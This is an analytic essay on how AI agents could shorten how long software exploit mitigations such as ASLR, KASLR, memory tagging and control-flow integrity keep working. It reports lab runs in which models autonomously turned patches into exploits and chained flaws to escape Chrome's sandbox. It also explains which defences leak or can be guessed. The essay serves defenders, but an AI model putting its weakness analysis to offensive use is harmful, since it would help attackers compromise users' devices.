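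Google reported something closer to the exploit-building tests on 16 November. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that did this with no human involved, and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports its use in real attacks. Anthropic had shown the same ability on Linux in April, so attackers had it within about seven months. However, turning a patch into an exploit does not always mean getting past a mitigation, because there may be none in the way if the patched flaw is in a web application's logic.

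The lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that attackers have not done it. An exploit may show no sign that AI helped write it, although Google did see such signs in May. The groups most likely to attack a hardened phone or browser also have the strongest reasons to keep their methods secret, and the RAND study showed that a skilled group can do so for years. The evidence is better for ordinary crime, because the British agency sees incidents across many sectors and still described familiar weaknesses. Attackers may have easier victims, as they did in the years after DEP shipped.

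Weak tools are unlikely to be the only reason. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) found that two newer models could take over a well-defended simulated network with no planted way in, in a controlled test with safeguards switched off. The agent software in current attacks is also noisy and easy to detect, though the National Cyber Security Centre warned that later versions might favour stealth. Noise matters particularly for defences such as ASLR and memory tagging, which work best when somebody notices the failed guesses.

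## How much could AI shorten the lifespan of a mitigation?

There is no public case of attackers using AI to defeat an exploit mitigation, so estimates of how far AI shortens lifespans have to rely on laboratory results and the history of older defences. Under middling assumptions, AI would cut the lifespan of a defence that would once have lasted five years before bypasses became routine to a little over two years. Other defensible assumptions give anything from eight months to four years. The range is wide mostly because people disagree about why older defences lasted as long as they did.

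### The step AI speeds up most

AI can do little to shorten the time to the first published weakness, because researchers often published one within months of a defence's release or even earlier. The first bypass typically followed within a year or two. The evidence for a speed-up is strongest for the last step, from first bypass to routine bypass, which took about three years for DEP on Windows and about two for ASLR. By then the weakness is public, but attackers still have to adapt a known method to each new flaw and each new version of a product, which agents do cheaply.

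Agents can draw on many known attack methods. Hu and colleagues judged 31 of 51 Linux kernel defences bypassable or obsolete. They also sorted public kernel exploits into 64 recurring attack vectors and found no defence against 23 of them.

Anthropic measured how well models could turn a released patch into an attack on machines that had not yet installed it. Claude Mythos Preview used 18 recent Firefox patches to build eight exploits that ran code, without human help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic concluded that the old bottleneck, a shortage of people who can work backwards from a patch, "has largely fallen away". It added that real attackers also spend time finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

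The largest test came in mid-October 2026, when OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the latest Linux kernel. *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes how one group of agents selected the roughly 7 percent of the code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach. Other agents searched that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours, and triage agents reproduced 1,724 of them. A final group attacked the most promising flaws on machines running an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard protections on, and gained full control through 948 distinct flaws. The run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's prices, or about $1,280 per successfully exploited flaw.

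OpenAI reported no matching run with the protections off, so the test gives no survival fraction. The test does show that people with such a model no longer need rare skill to get past a normal Linux set-up from an ordinary account. Few people have one. OpenAI released the model in November only to selected security customers, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). Bypasses won't become routine until attackers get comparable tools.

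AI has also got past Linux's defences against outsiders, which had stopped Mythos Preview in April. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) reported that in October another unreleased Anthropic model broke into servers over a network without logging in. The servers were ones that use an optional networking feature. The same model combined four flaws to escape Chrome's sandbox on a Mac after a single visit to a web page. Anthropic says this took "little human involvement" but does not say what people did at each step.

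### Have agents found new weaknesses?

Until the autumn, the evidence suggested that agents mostly reused other people's ideas. Anthropic, Heelan and Calif's chief executive had each said roughly this about the models they used.

OpenAI's Linux run is the best 2026 case on the other side. In a sample of 166 exploits, its researchers found ten techniques that were new both to them and to the outside kernel exploitation experts they consulted. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), five of the ten were data-only techniques, four concerned the arrangement of kernel memory, and one involved confusing one type of object with another.

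Ten new techniques is a lot for one run. Hu and colleagues' 64 vectors came from about a decade of published exploits, although the two counts may define a technique differently. But a new technique doesn't necessarily expose a new weakness in a mitigation. Data-only attacks have always bypassed control-flow integrity, so five more of them don't reveal a new flaw in its design. OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the ten broke an assumption a defence relied on.

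The run still weakens the hope that agents will struggle against new defences because few ideas about them have been published. If agents also devise their own techniques, being new protects a defence less, and the first bypass may come sooner too.

### A simple model

Suppose a defence would last L years without AI, counted from first shipment to routine bypass. Attackers spend some share of that time, f, on work that AI can speed up, such as finding a suitable flaw, adapting a known weakness and making the exploit reliable. The rest passes for reasons that AI does not change, such as the wait until enough people own the protected product to make it worth attacking. If AI does the work s times as fast, the new lifespan is

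L × ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose L is five years (roughly how long ASLR on Windows lasted by this measure), f is 0.6 and s is 10. Three of the five years are work that AI speeds up, and they shrink to 0.3 years. The other two years don't change, so the defence lasts 2.3 years. Making the agents ten times faster again, with s at 100, only reduces the total to 2.03 years, and no speed-up can bring it below two.

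This formula is known in computer science as Amdahl's law, and it shows why extra processors stop helping once a program spends most of its time on steps that it cannot split up. For the same reason, f matters more than s here. Raising f from 0.6 to 0.8, with s still at 10, gives a lifespan of 1.4 years, which is shorter than any speed-up could make it with f at 0.6.

The three rows below are scenarios chosen to cover the range of outcomes consistent with the evidence. They are not forecasts, and each starts from a lifespan of five years.

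| Scenario | Share of the lifespan that is work (f) | Speed-up (s) | New lifespan | Shortest possible at that f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.3 | 3 | 4.0 years | 3.5 years |
| Middle | 0.6 | 10 | 2.3 years | 2.0 years |
| Fast | 0.9 | 25 | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |

The speed-ups have some basis in real cases. Calif's estimate of the time it saved on its Chrome exploit implies a speed-up, s, of at least two to four. The high figure comes from comparing costs. The 2017 RAND study estimated the labour cost of one exploit, including the search for the flaw, at about $30,000, which is about 23 times OpenAI's figure of $1,279. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, since OpenAI's figure leaves out staff time and the RAND group's exploits probably had to be more robust than proofs of concept.

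These numbers also go out of date quickly. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven publicly available models on one serious, previously unknown flaw in V8. No model could find it in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July and one for about $4 in September. Xint sells AI security testing, and one flaw is a tiny sample. Even if the trend is general, the lifespan model implies that a further tenfold fall in cost would barely shorten lifespans unless it also raised f.

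### How much of a lifespan is work?

Nobody has measured f, and the historical cases suggest different values. It looks small for DEP, because attackers spent years on easier targets before they needed a bypass. It seems even smaller for Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement. Calif had a working exploit 234 days after Apple announced the defence, but only six days after finding the flaws. If those six days were all the work involved, f was under 3 percent, and an infinitely fast agent would have saved less than a week.

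That reading leaves out why nobody had published an exploit sooner. Skilled people are scarce and have other targets, so part of the time when nothing seems to happen is spent waiting for them to be available. AI shortens that wait, so the wait belongs in f even though nobody was trying to break the defence at the time.

Timothée Chauvin, who worked with Epoch AI on its assessment of Mythos Preview, gives a rough measure of the queue in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*. In 2025, about 4,000 flaws were rated critical, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added about 240 to its list of flaws under attack. Chauvin attributes the 17-fold gap mostly to attackers' lack of time, which would make f large for most software. Attackers may instead have left the other critical flaws alone because 240 were enough to get them into the networks they wanted, in which case AI would change much less. Which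 explanation is right matters more than any benchmark score for choosing between the slow scenario and the fast one.

### Tokens instead of people

Heelan takes the first view and goes further, expecting that a state or criminal group's ability to write exploits and break into networks will soon depend on how many tokens it can buy rather than how many hackers it employs. Two conditions must hold before money can replace people. An agent with the right tools must be able to explore possible solutions without human help, and it must have a fast, accurate way to check whether a solution works. Exploit development meets both conditions, and solutions can be checked quickly and accurately because an exploit either performs the forbidden action or fails.

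Heelan's experiment supported this, within limits. As the tasks got harder, Heelan could still get solutions by using more tokens, and the budget ran out before the models stopped making progress. OpenAI had likewise found more and better flaws by using more tokens. In the lifespan model, s then depends partly on spending, and f rises because the work no longer has to wait for skilled people.

OpenAI's run produced 948 exploits for $1.2 million. At the RAND study's salary figures, that money would employ about six exploit developers for a year, and at the study's pace they would produce about 40 exploits. Groups with money but no experts gain the most from this change, though groups that already employ experts also get more output from them.

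By Heelan's account, extra tokens buy less where an agent cannot rehearse on its own copy of the software.

### Do tedious mitigations become useless?

Computer security researcher Mathias Payer argues in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* that agents make tedious mitigations useless. He describes a chain of agents in which the first reads the code and writes up suspected flaws, the second checks whether an attacker can reach them, the third makes the program crash and the last turns the crash into an exploit. Each agent gets feedback from a running program, so it can gradually improve its attempt. A mitigation that mainly adds steps gives such an agent more work but doesn't stop it. Payer therefore expects exploits to become a cheap commodity, which would destroy the market for them, and thinks agents currently favour attackers.

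The word "useless" overstated the evidence from spring 2026. ASLR, canaries and the V8 heap sandbox, the kind of defence Payer has in mind, still stopped most of the exploits that the strongest agents had built without those defences in place. The October results fit the claim better, but they come mainly from Linux, where many defences already had known gaps.

Tedium also protects defenders even when it doesn't stop an attack, because every extra step uses tokens and adds a chance of failure. A mitigation that raises the cost of an exploit from $100 to $1,000 still matters to a criminal who wants to attack thousands of small victims with slightly different software, but it would hardly matter to a government trying to break into one valuable phone. Payer's commodity market would arrive first for widely used, standard software, where one exploit works on many machines.

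### Will the flaws run out?

A mitigation matters only while the software it protects has exploitable flaws. If defenders used AI to find and fix nearly all of them, even attackers who could defeat every mitigation would have few flaws left to exploit. Chauvin expects something close to this in the long run.

Chauvin argues that defenders who find most of a program's flaws will probably also find most of the ones attackers know about. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws, of which attackers have found 20. If defenders find 50 at random, they will on average find only one of the attackers' 20, and the other 19 will still work. If defenders find 800, the attackers are left with about four. People could never search that thoroughly because reading code takes so much labour. Older automated testing was also limited, because somebody had to set it up for each part of a program. AI agents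 can cover a whole codebase. If both sides use the same model, they will also tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders further.

Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed, and infers that no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did. Later results count against that inference, at least for Linux. Anthropic had scanned the kernel thousands of times by April, yet OpenAI's agents reproduced 1,724 flaws there in October. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* also reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. In an early run, 20 of 200 exploits reached full control through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned, which would be surprising if flaws were scarce. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's agents may have found some of the same flaws as Anthropic,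 over 99 percent of which were still unfixed in April.

According to Google figures reported by The Hacker News, the number of newly disclosed flaws in all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. This rise doesn't show whether the supply of flaws is running out, because a thorough search would produce a surge of reports before a decline.

Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to gain in the end. They compare AI with fuzzers, tools that feed a program random inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers worried people when they first appeared and later became a standard part of defence. Niels Provos, who has worked on vulnerabilities for thirty years, doubts that fixing flaws one by one can keep up. In *The Day After the Zero-Days* (2026), he argues for designs that make whole classes of flaw irrelevant.

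Until the supply of vulnerabilities shrinks, slow updates keep old ones exploitable. Publishing a fix reveals the flaw to anyone who studies it, and Chauvin notes that many industrial machines and household devices rarely or never receive updates. Chauvin therefore expects a rough 2026 and 2027, even though the long run favours defence. Weakened mitigations matter most on these machines, because nothing else prevents attackers from exploiting a known flaw.

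A shrinking supply of flaws also makes some weakened mitigations more useful, such as ASLR and Chrome's sandboxes, which often force an attacker to find several flaws instead of one. If defenders fix 75 percent of the flaws that attackers know about, a quarter of one-flaw exploits survive. An exploit that needs four flaws, as the October attack on Chrome did, survives only if all four remain unfixed, which has a 0.4 percent chance (0.25 to the fourth power). The real figure would be higher because attackers can sometimes replace a fixed flaw with another.

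### Vendors can run the same agents

Vendors can use agents to search for vulnerabilities before a product ships, when a fix costs least and no attacker has the code. Chauvin and Carlini et al. both focus on new code, but the same search can also look for gaps in a mitigation's coverage, like the one in FreeBSD.

In the model, such testing raises L. To keep a five-year lifespan in the middle scenario, a vendor would have to build a defence that would have lasted almost 11 years without AI. That would be hard if the defence's design is weak, and more plausible if most of its early failures come from gaps in coverage.

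Attackers can use AI models released after a vendor tested its mitigation, which gives them a lasting advantage. The vendor can retest software every few months and ship fixes, but it cannot easily change a processor that customers already own. Apple spent about half a decade developing Memory Integrity Enforcement. If attackers could routinely bypass such a defence after only 2.3 years, its successor would have to be in development well before the first version went on sale.

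### Signs to watch for

The table lists observations that should move a forecaster towards one scenario or another.

| Observation | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival fraction of the best agents (29 percent in May 2026) | Stays below a third | Passes a half | Approaches 100 percent |
| Newly released mitigations | Experts with AI still need months | Experts with AI need days or weeks | Agents succeed alone within weeks of release |
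| New techniques from agents | Mostly variations on known ones | Occasional new weaknesses in older defences | Regular new weaknesses in recent designs |
| Criminal attacks | Familiar weaknesses, few mitigations involved | Published bypasses in use within about two years | Published bypasses in use within months |

The first row is the most urgent to remeasure. Mythos Preview solved about 17 percent of ExploitGym's tasks in May, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent in November, up from 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The tests may have used different time limits, and an overall score doesn't measure how much the defences hindered the model.

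Calif took six days to defeat Apple's memory tagging, which already matches the middle scenario in the second row, although its attack started from an account on the Mac. Progress in the last row still looks slow, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw only familiar weaknesses in November.

A rise in the number of zero-days under attack in 2026 would not by itself show that mitigations are wearing out faster, because AI could simply be finding more flaws. More attacks that get through a fully updated phone or browser would be much better evidence. Google tracked 90 zero-days under attack in 2025, down from a record of 100, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026), and Google Cloud noted that vendors' improvements had made browsers and phones harder to exploit.

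Memory Integrity Enforcement also lets us check the scenarios against dates. If it would have lasted five years without AI, routine bypass would come in May 2026 in the fast scenario, about January 2028 in the middle one and September 2029 in the slow one. May 2026 passed with no public sign of routine bypass. But agents as strong as Mythos Preview appeared only in April 2026, and counting the fast scenario's eight months from then moves its date to December 2026.

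## Which mitigations should hold up against automated search?

AI speeds up some parts of defeating a mitigation far more than others, so some mitigations should become ineffective much sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic suggested that defences that rely on friction, which makes an attack tedious, may weaken, while hard barriers should keep their value. This is a reasonable first guess, but one of Anthropic's two examples of a hard barrier is KASLR, which researchers have found several easy ways to bypass.

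### Friction and hard barriers

In their 7 April account of Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic argued that mitigations that depend mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker", because models working at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They gave KASLR and W^X as examples of mitigations that act as barriers instead. W^X, the rule behind non-executable memory, lets a program write to a piece of memory or run code from it, but never both.

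KASLR counts as a barrier in this account because an attacker needs a second flaw to learn the kernel's layout, no matter how long they keep trying.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) gave examples of friction: extra hops between machines inside a network, rate limits, unusual ports and login codes sent by text message. It recommended controls that hold even against an attacker with unlimited patience, such as credentials tied to a physical device, tokens that expire, and removing network paths instead of making them inconvenient.

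This advice concerns networks, and Anthropic has not published a similar sorting of canaries, heap defences or memory tagging. The network examples don't apply directly to these mitigations. A rate limit, for example, is friction if the attacker only has to wait, but it can add years to an attack that depends on guessing a random number that changes after every failure.

### Does KASLR qualify as a barrier?

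Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a way past KASLR that needed no memory corruption, because the Linux kernel deliberately exposes one of its pointers to ordinary programs.

Google Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by doing nothing at all* (2025) describes a more serious failure on Google's Pixel phones. A researcher had a flaw that allowed writing anywhere in the kernel's memory, and did not need an address leak to exploit it. Linux keeps a second view of physical memory, and on 64-bit Arm processors it no longer randomizes where that view begins. Pixel phones also load the kernel at the same physical location every time they start. The kernel's data is therefore always at a predictable address in the second view, wherever KASLR puts the main view.

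An attacker can't run code from the second view, which rules out code reuse. But attackers who target the Linux kernel often only need to read and change its data.

The developers left this gap deliberately, because Linux can accept extra memory while running and they decided that keeping the randomization alongside that feature was not worth the engineering effort. When the researcher reported both problems, the Linux kernel team and Google's Pixel team replied that the behaviour was intended. Project Zero called this fatalism "regrettable", although the same researcher had argued three years earlier that KASLR no longer worked against local attackers. A defence can become ineffective sooner if its own developers give up on it.

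Developers have since proposed repairs. In January, Jenkins (2026), in *[RFC PATCH] arm64* argued for restoring the randomization, partly because randomizing the kernel's physical location would not be enough. Jenkins could still predict the location of some memory soon after a restart with more than 90 percent accuracy. In May, ardb (2026), in *arm64*, posted the fifth version of a patch set that would remove the kernel's data from the second view.

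KASLR's strength depends on where an attacker starts. It can be no obstacle to some attackers, but it looks much better against those who come in over a network. Project Zero still considers it important against network attacks. It noted that neither its own researchers nor Google's threat intelligence team had seen real attackers use a hardware leak to get past KASLR on Android.

### Three questions to ask instead

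A useful way to judge whether a mitigation should hold up against automated search is to ask what an attacker must obtain to defeat it and whether they can obtain it in private. This includes whether the attacker needs a second flaw, whether the secret the mitigation relies on is generated afresh on each target, and whether failed attempts are visible.

If a defence forces attackers to find another flaw, its strength depends on how scarce flaws are. AI is making them easier to find, as OpenAI's October run on Linux showed, while patches make them scarcer. The balance may differ between products. An address leak is harder to find in Chrome, where Esage found that pure leaks are rare, than in a kernel that exposes its own pointers.

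An attacker can reuse what they learn about a mitigation only if it is also true on other machines. The list of destinations that Control Flow Guard permits is the same in every copy of a given Windows program, so an agent can search it for weeks on one machine, and whatever it finds should work on others. ASLR's offset differs between machines, so learning it on one doesn't help on another.

Visibility matters because a defender can react to a failure only if it leaves a trace. The table applies all three questions to defences with very different records.

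| Defence and attacker | Takes a second flaw? | Fresh secret on each target? | Failed try visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Flow Guard | Often not | No secret | Rarely, since attackers can rehearse in private |
| ASLR | Usually, an address leak | Yes | A wrong guess usually crashes the program |
| KASLR, attacker with an account | Sometimes | Once per start, with gaps such as the Pixel's | Often not, since leaks can be silent |
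| KASLR, attacker on the network | Usually | Once per start | A wrong guess can crash the machine |
| Memory tagging | Not if the attacker guesses correctly | Yes, for each new object | Yes, with immediate checking |
| Shadow stack | Attackers go around it | No secret | Rarely, since attackers can rehearse in private |

A defence can be strong without a secret. A shadow stack permits one destination for each return, so an attacker has nothing to guess. But if such a defence has a gap, an attacker who finds it in private can use it against every machine with the same software.

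### Why tries on the victim's machine matter

An attacker can crash their own copy of a program a million times without anybody noticing. On-target tries have to happen on the victim's machine, where the defender can count them and sometimes stop them. With AI, private search takes much less effort, but the target doesn't allow any more tries.

Heelan is less sure of agents in tasks where one mistake can end the attempt. He suggests watching for progress in a similar job, keeping large online services running, where an agent that deletes the live database cannot undo the mistake and try again. If companies successfully sell agents that do this work unaided, using general-purpose models, the same models can probably also operate inside a victim's network.

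Failed exploit attempts have exposed attackers before. In 2008 a Microsoft team led by John Lambert was studying crash reports from Windows computers and found crashes caused by unreliable attempts to exploit a flaw that Microsoft did not know about. An interview published by the security firm LevelBlue recounts how Microsoft's malware analysts then searched their large collection of malware for programs that used the flaw and found very few, so the attack was still rare. Microsoft released an urgent fix outside its usual schedule, according to Globes' *How threat intelligence became key to Microsoft's computer security*. The following month the Conficker worm began spreading through the same flaw on the many machines that had not installed the update.

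Outsiders have used the same method. Virus Bulletin's *Windows Error Reporting used to discover new attacks* (2014) describes how the security firm Websense looked for crashes caused by failed attempts to exploit an Internet Explorer flaw. The firm found several new targeted attacks, including one on a mobile network operator.

### How many tries does a target allow?

In iOS 14, released in 2020, Apple limited the number of tries an attacker gets against iMessage. Groß (2021), a Project Zero researcher, worked out the changes in about a week. The older design loaded the iPhone's system libraries at one random address, which stayed the same until the phone restarted. An attacker who could tell which messages had crashed the messaging service could locate the libraries with about 20 messages, without the owner touching anything. In iOS 14, a crash of this kind causes the phone to move the libraries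 before the service starts again.

The phone also waits before restarting the service, and the wait doubles with each crash up to about 20 minutes. Groß estimated that an attack relying on repeated crashes would now take between several hours and half a day instead of a few minutes. The phone appears to notify Apple's servers when a message crashes the service. Groß could not tell what Apple does with these notices but said they would be a fairly clear sign of an attacker guessing. Other companies' apps had weaker protection at the time.

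A delay helps more when the secret is longer. At 20 minutes per try, an attacker gets 72 tries a day. Finding a 16-bit secret that changes after every failure takes 65,536 tries on average, or about two and a half years. In 2004, with no limit on the rate of tries, Shacham and colleagues guessed a fixed 16-bit offset in 216 seconds on average.

The same delay would do little to protect a 4-bit memory tag. With a 1 in 16 chance per try, the attacker has even odds of success after about 11 tries, which would take less than four hours. A tag that short needs a person or program to notice the crashes. If the exploit needs three correct guesses in a row, the attacker reaches even odds after about 2,800 tries, which would take more than five weeks.

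An attacker who doesn't care whose phone they break into can instead try once on each of many phones. If each try has a 1 in 16 chance of working, an attack on 1,000 phones would succeed on about 62 and crash on the rest. If the exploit needed three correct guesses, the attacker would have about a one in five chance of breaking into at least one phone. Either way, the vendor could receive hundreds of crash reports that point to the same flaw. Spyware makers, who want to keep using an expensive exploit for years, have more to lose from this than a criminal who plans to use one for a weekend.

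Guessing sometimes takes computing time or money. If AI made such a search 1,000 times cheaper, the defender could restore the old cost by adding about ten bits of entropy, which would make the search 1,024 times larger. In 2022, Linux's standard library accidentally lost nearly ten bits of entropy.

The calculation assumes that no addresses leak. Extra entropy is an easy way to protect against guessing, but it doesn't help against leaks, because one leaked address removes all the bits at once.

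Some failed guesses are also invisible, as the PACMAN and TikTag speculative-execution attacks showed. Apple designed Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) to block such guesses, and says supporting it took more chip resources than the company had ever devoted to security, including processor area, processor speed and memory for the tags.

Visible failures help only if somebody acts on them. Chauvin expects AI-run intrusions to remain a problem long after the supply of flaws has shrunk, especially for small organisations that used not to be worth attackers' time. Few of these organisations have anyone reading crash reports, so automatic limits built into the product, such as Apple's delay, are likely to help them more.

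After Calif's exploit on a Mac, Schneier on Security's *macOS kernel memory corruption exploit* (2026) included the argument that designers built hardware protections such as MIE for "a pre-AI threat model". The argument is right about the date but doesn't settle much, because Calif's team needed suitable flaws, which it could look for in private.

### Modelling defences as a graph

The three questions apply to one defence at a time, but real systems combine many. Jacobs and colleagues developed a way to study combinations in their survey of memory corruption attacks. They call a defence fragile if it is likely to fail when assumptions about how people deploy it, what attackers can do, or how it interacts with other software do not fully hold.

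Their method represents exploitation as a graph. Each point is something the attacker has, such as a bad pointer, the ability to read memory, or knowledge of where code is located. Each line is an action that uses one or more of these to gain another. For instance, an attacker with a bad pointer may be able to read memory, which may reveal an address. If the attacker can also overwrite a return address, they can then take control.

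A defence removes lines from the graph or denies the attacker some piece of knowledge. A program then starts with only the attacker's input and the victim's ordinary memory, and repeatedly adds every capability the attacker can reach from there, until nothing new appears. If the attacker can still reach a goal under the conditions the designers assumed, the defence has at most lengthened the route, and the design is fragile.

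The graph contains more than 50 actions that a defence could block. Jacobs and colleagues mapped 40 defences onto it, including W^X, Anthropic's other example of a hard barrier. On its own, W^X left all six of the attacker's goals reachable, from leaking information to running arbitrary code. Attackers similarly got round DEP by reusing code.

W^X is still essential. Many graphics processors let programs overwrite their own code, and when Jacobs and colleagues removed W^X to model these processors, every defence against control-flow hijacking became fragile. An attacker could rewrite the code without touching a pointer. W^X therefore offers very little protection alone, but other defences depend on it, so neither "friction" nor "barrier" describes it fully.

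Defences that hid code by shuffling it failed once an attacker could leak pointers, because a program's ordinary data contains many pointers to its code. Defences that prevented pointers from becoming invalid, or caught invalid ones at first use, generally worked as their designers claimed. The exception was one bounds checker's faster mode, which checked writes but not reads and left four known attacks possible.

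The method suits the study of automated search because it assumes an attacker who has the source code and can run the program as often as they like. But it doesn't account for attempts on the real target. The graph leaves out crashes, probabilities and prices, so it doesn't count the risk that a defence adds to each attempt.

It also tests designs, not products, so it would not have caught the FreeBSD compiler setting that left a function without a canary. Jacobs and colleagues built the graph from known attacks and acknowledge that no such model can be complete. If any of the ten techniques that OpenAI's agents devised in October adds a new line to the graph, a defence that looks sound today could turn out to be fragile.

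### When two sound defences fail together

The study's most useful example combines Rust with control-flow integrity (CFI). Safe Rust, the part of the language where the compiler enforces memory safety, prevents bad pointers, and CFI checks the destinations of jumps in the C code. According to the graph, either one alone stops an attacker from hijacking a program's control flow.

Suppose a company rewrites half of a C program in Rust and protects the remaining C with CFI. A flaw in the C half lets an attacker corrupt a function pointer that both halves use. CFI would stop the C code from calling through the corrupted pointer, but the Rust code calls through it without a check because its design assumes that every pointer it receives is valid. The attacker takes control even though both defences work as designed.

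Earlier researchers had demonstrated this problem. Jacobs and colleagues tested whether their method would predict it, and it did, even for one of the strongest forms of CFI in use, a fine-grained check on calls paired with Intel's shadow stack.

They then looked for defences that would protect C code well enough for it to be combined with Rust. From 14 defences that act early in an attack, they found 55 minimal combinations that blocked every attacker goal in a program written only in C. Only four of the 55 remained safe when the program also contained Rust. All four prevent pointers from going bad. The others catch a bad pointer only when the C code tries to use it, which is too late if Rust uses it first.

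The result assumes that nothing separates the program's Rust and C code, and checking the pointers passed between them would help. Rust's developers have acknowledged that Rust code needs control-flow integrity (CFI) too. The result matters more as AI makes it easier to convert C to Rust. Anthropic recommends using language models to convert self-contained C modules, and every partial conversion creates another boundary between the two languages.

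### What could replace mitigations?

Mitigations are designed for programs that contain memory corruption flaws. Four alternatives are meant to prevent such flaws or to limit the damage from flaws of any kind.

| Approach | Best evidence | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Large fall in Android's share of memory-safety flaws | Writing new code differently, replacing old code | Unsafe sections, neighbouring C code, logic flaws |
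| Capability hardware (CHERI) | Analysis of the design | New processors and adapted software | Misuse of genuine pointers, logic flaws |
| Sandboxing | Exploits of phones and browsers need extra flaws | Splitting programs into restricted parts | Logic flaws, flaws in whatever the sandbox can reach |
| Formal verification | Proofs for small systems | Years of expert work | Errors in the specification or assumptions |

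**Memory-safe languages** have the strongest field evidence. By Google's count, memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20 percent in 2025, after Google began writing most new code in languages such as Rust. Google didn't have to replace all the old C and C++ code, because developers gradually find and fix its flaws, and the total falls once new code stops adding more. The percentage slightly overstates the case, since it could also fall if other kinds of flaw became more common.

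By the same logic, Anthropic suggests leaving existing C and C++ code in place but requiring a justification for writing more.

Programs written in memory-safe languages can still corrupt memory. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in such a language. Languages like Rust let programmers mark sections of code as unsafe and handle raw pointers there, which is unavoidable in software that interacts directly with hardware. The flaw was in one of these sections. It would let a customer's virtual machine write outside its permitted memory on the host, which could easily crash the host.

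That result is a reason to use unsafe sections sparingly and check them closely, but it is a weak reason to prefer C, where the whole program is effectively unsafe. An agent searching a Rust program for memory corruption can concentrate on the unsafe sections, but so can the program's defenders.

Logic flaws, in which a program does something its designers never meant to permit, can occur in any language. Mythos Preview found several that let an attacker log in without a password. But they are harder for agents to search for, because memory corruption usually triggers a testing tool that confirms the flaw, whereas a program with a logic flaw appears to run normally. Carlini and colleagues therefore lacked the nearly perfect check on the model's reports that they had for memory corruption. By Heelan's reasoning, an agent without a fast and accurate check gets less from each token it uses.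 Memory safety may therefore slow automated attackers even when it only pushes them towards other flaws.

**Capability hardware** builds memory safety into the processor, which helps protect C and C++ code that nobody will rewrite. In CHERI, the best-known design, every pointer carries the limits of the memory it may touch and a marker that ordinary data cannot imitate. The processor blocks memory access through any pointer that lacks the marker or points outside its limits. Unlike memory tagging, this doesn't rely on a secret that an attacker could guess or leak.

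Jacobs and colleagues found that CHERI blocked forged and overwritten pointers but did not by itself stop an attacker from swapping one genuine pointer for another, which a type confusion flaw can allow. The attacker could then redirect the program among its existing functions, but only within the compartment, the walled-off part of the program, that contains the flaw. Protection against use-after-free flaws needs additional software. CHERI pointers are twice the usual size, and developers must recompile their software and sometimes change it. Arm has built a prototype CHERI processor, but CHERI has no record in mainstream phones or PCs comparable to Rust's in Android, so nobody knows how it would fare against years of determined attack.

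**Sandboxing** restricts what part of a program can do, on the assumption that an attacker will take over that part. For example, Apple introduced BlastDoor in iOS 14 to process incoming messages in a sandbox. Groß found that it had almost no access to the phone's files and could not reach hardware drivers or open network connections. Apple wrote most of it in Swift, a memory-safe language, but it still passed some data to older C and Objective-C code. A separate limit on its requests to the kernel was not yet in force.

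Sandboxes have a good record of making attackers find more flaws, as the exploits against Chrome showed, but those flaws need not involve memory. Beer and Groß (2022) analysed FORCEDENTRY, an iPhone attack that Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, attributed to the spyware company NSO. The attack began with a heap overflow in image-decoding code, then escaped the sandbox using only logic flaws. Memory tagging might have interfered with the first stage, but it could not have affected the second.

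A sandbox also has to let its program do something useful, and an agent can study everything the sandbox permits. Sandboxes with few permissions should therefore hold up better than those with long lists of exceptions.

**Formal verification** should hold up best. Developers write a precise description of what a program should do and prove mathematically that the code matches it for every possible input. If the proof and its assumptions are sound, an attacker won't find the kinds of flaw it covers, however long they search. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers completed such a proof in 2009. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years, including tool development, whereas Linux has tens of millions of lines.

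A proof covers only what its specification describes. If the specification contains a mistake, the proven program will too, and a proof about code may not cover leaks through the processor. For now, the larger obstacle is the cost of writing proofs, which AI could reduce. Software can check a formal proof automatically, so writing proofs seems to meet Heelan's conditions for replacing experts with tokens about as well as writing exploits does, though people would still have to decide what the program should do.

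## How should defenders choose, test and retire mitigations?

Memory-safe languages and formal proofs will not reach most existing C and C++ code for many years. OpenSSF, an industry group that works on open-source security, cites an estimate in *Fill Out All The Margins* (2026) that rewriting all of that code would cost about $2.4 trillion. Defenders will therefore keep relying on mitigations, and their choices depend on what they control. A platform vendor can change the operating system and sometimes the processor. A software team chooses its compiler options and the operating system protections its program uses. An operator, such as a hospital running other people's software, controls only settings, updates and what can reach each machine.

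The table lists five decisions in the order that makes sense for most defenders.

| Decision | Platform vendor | Software team | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
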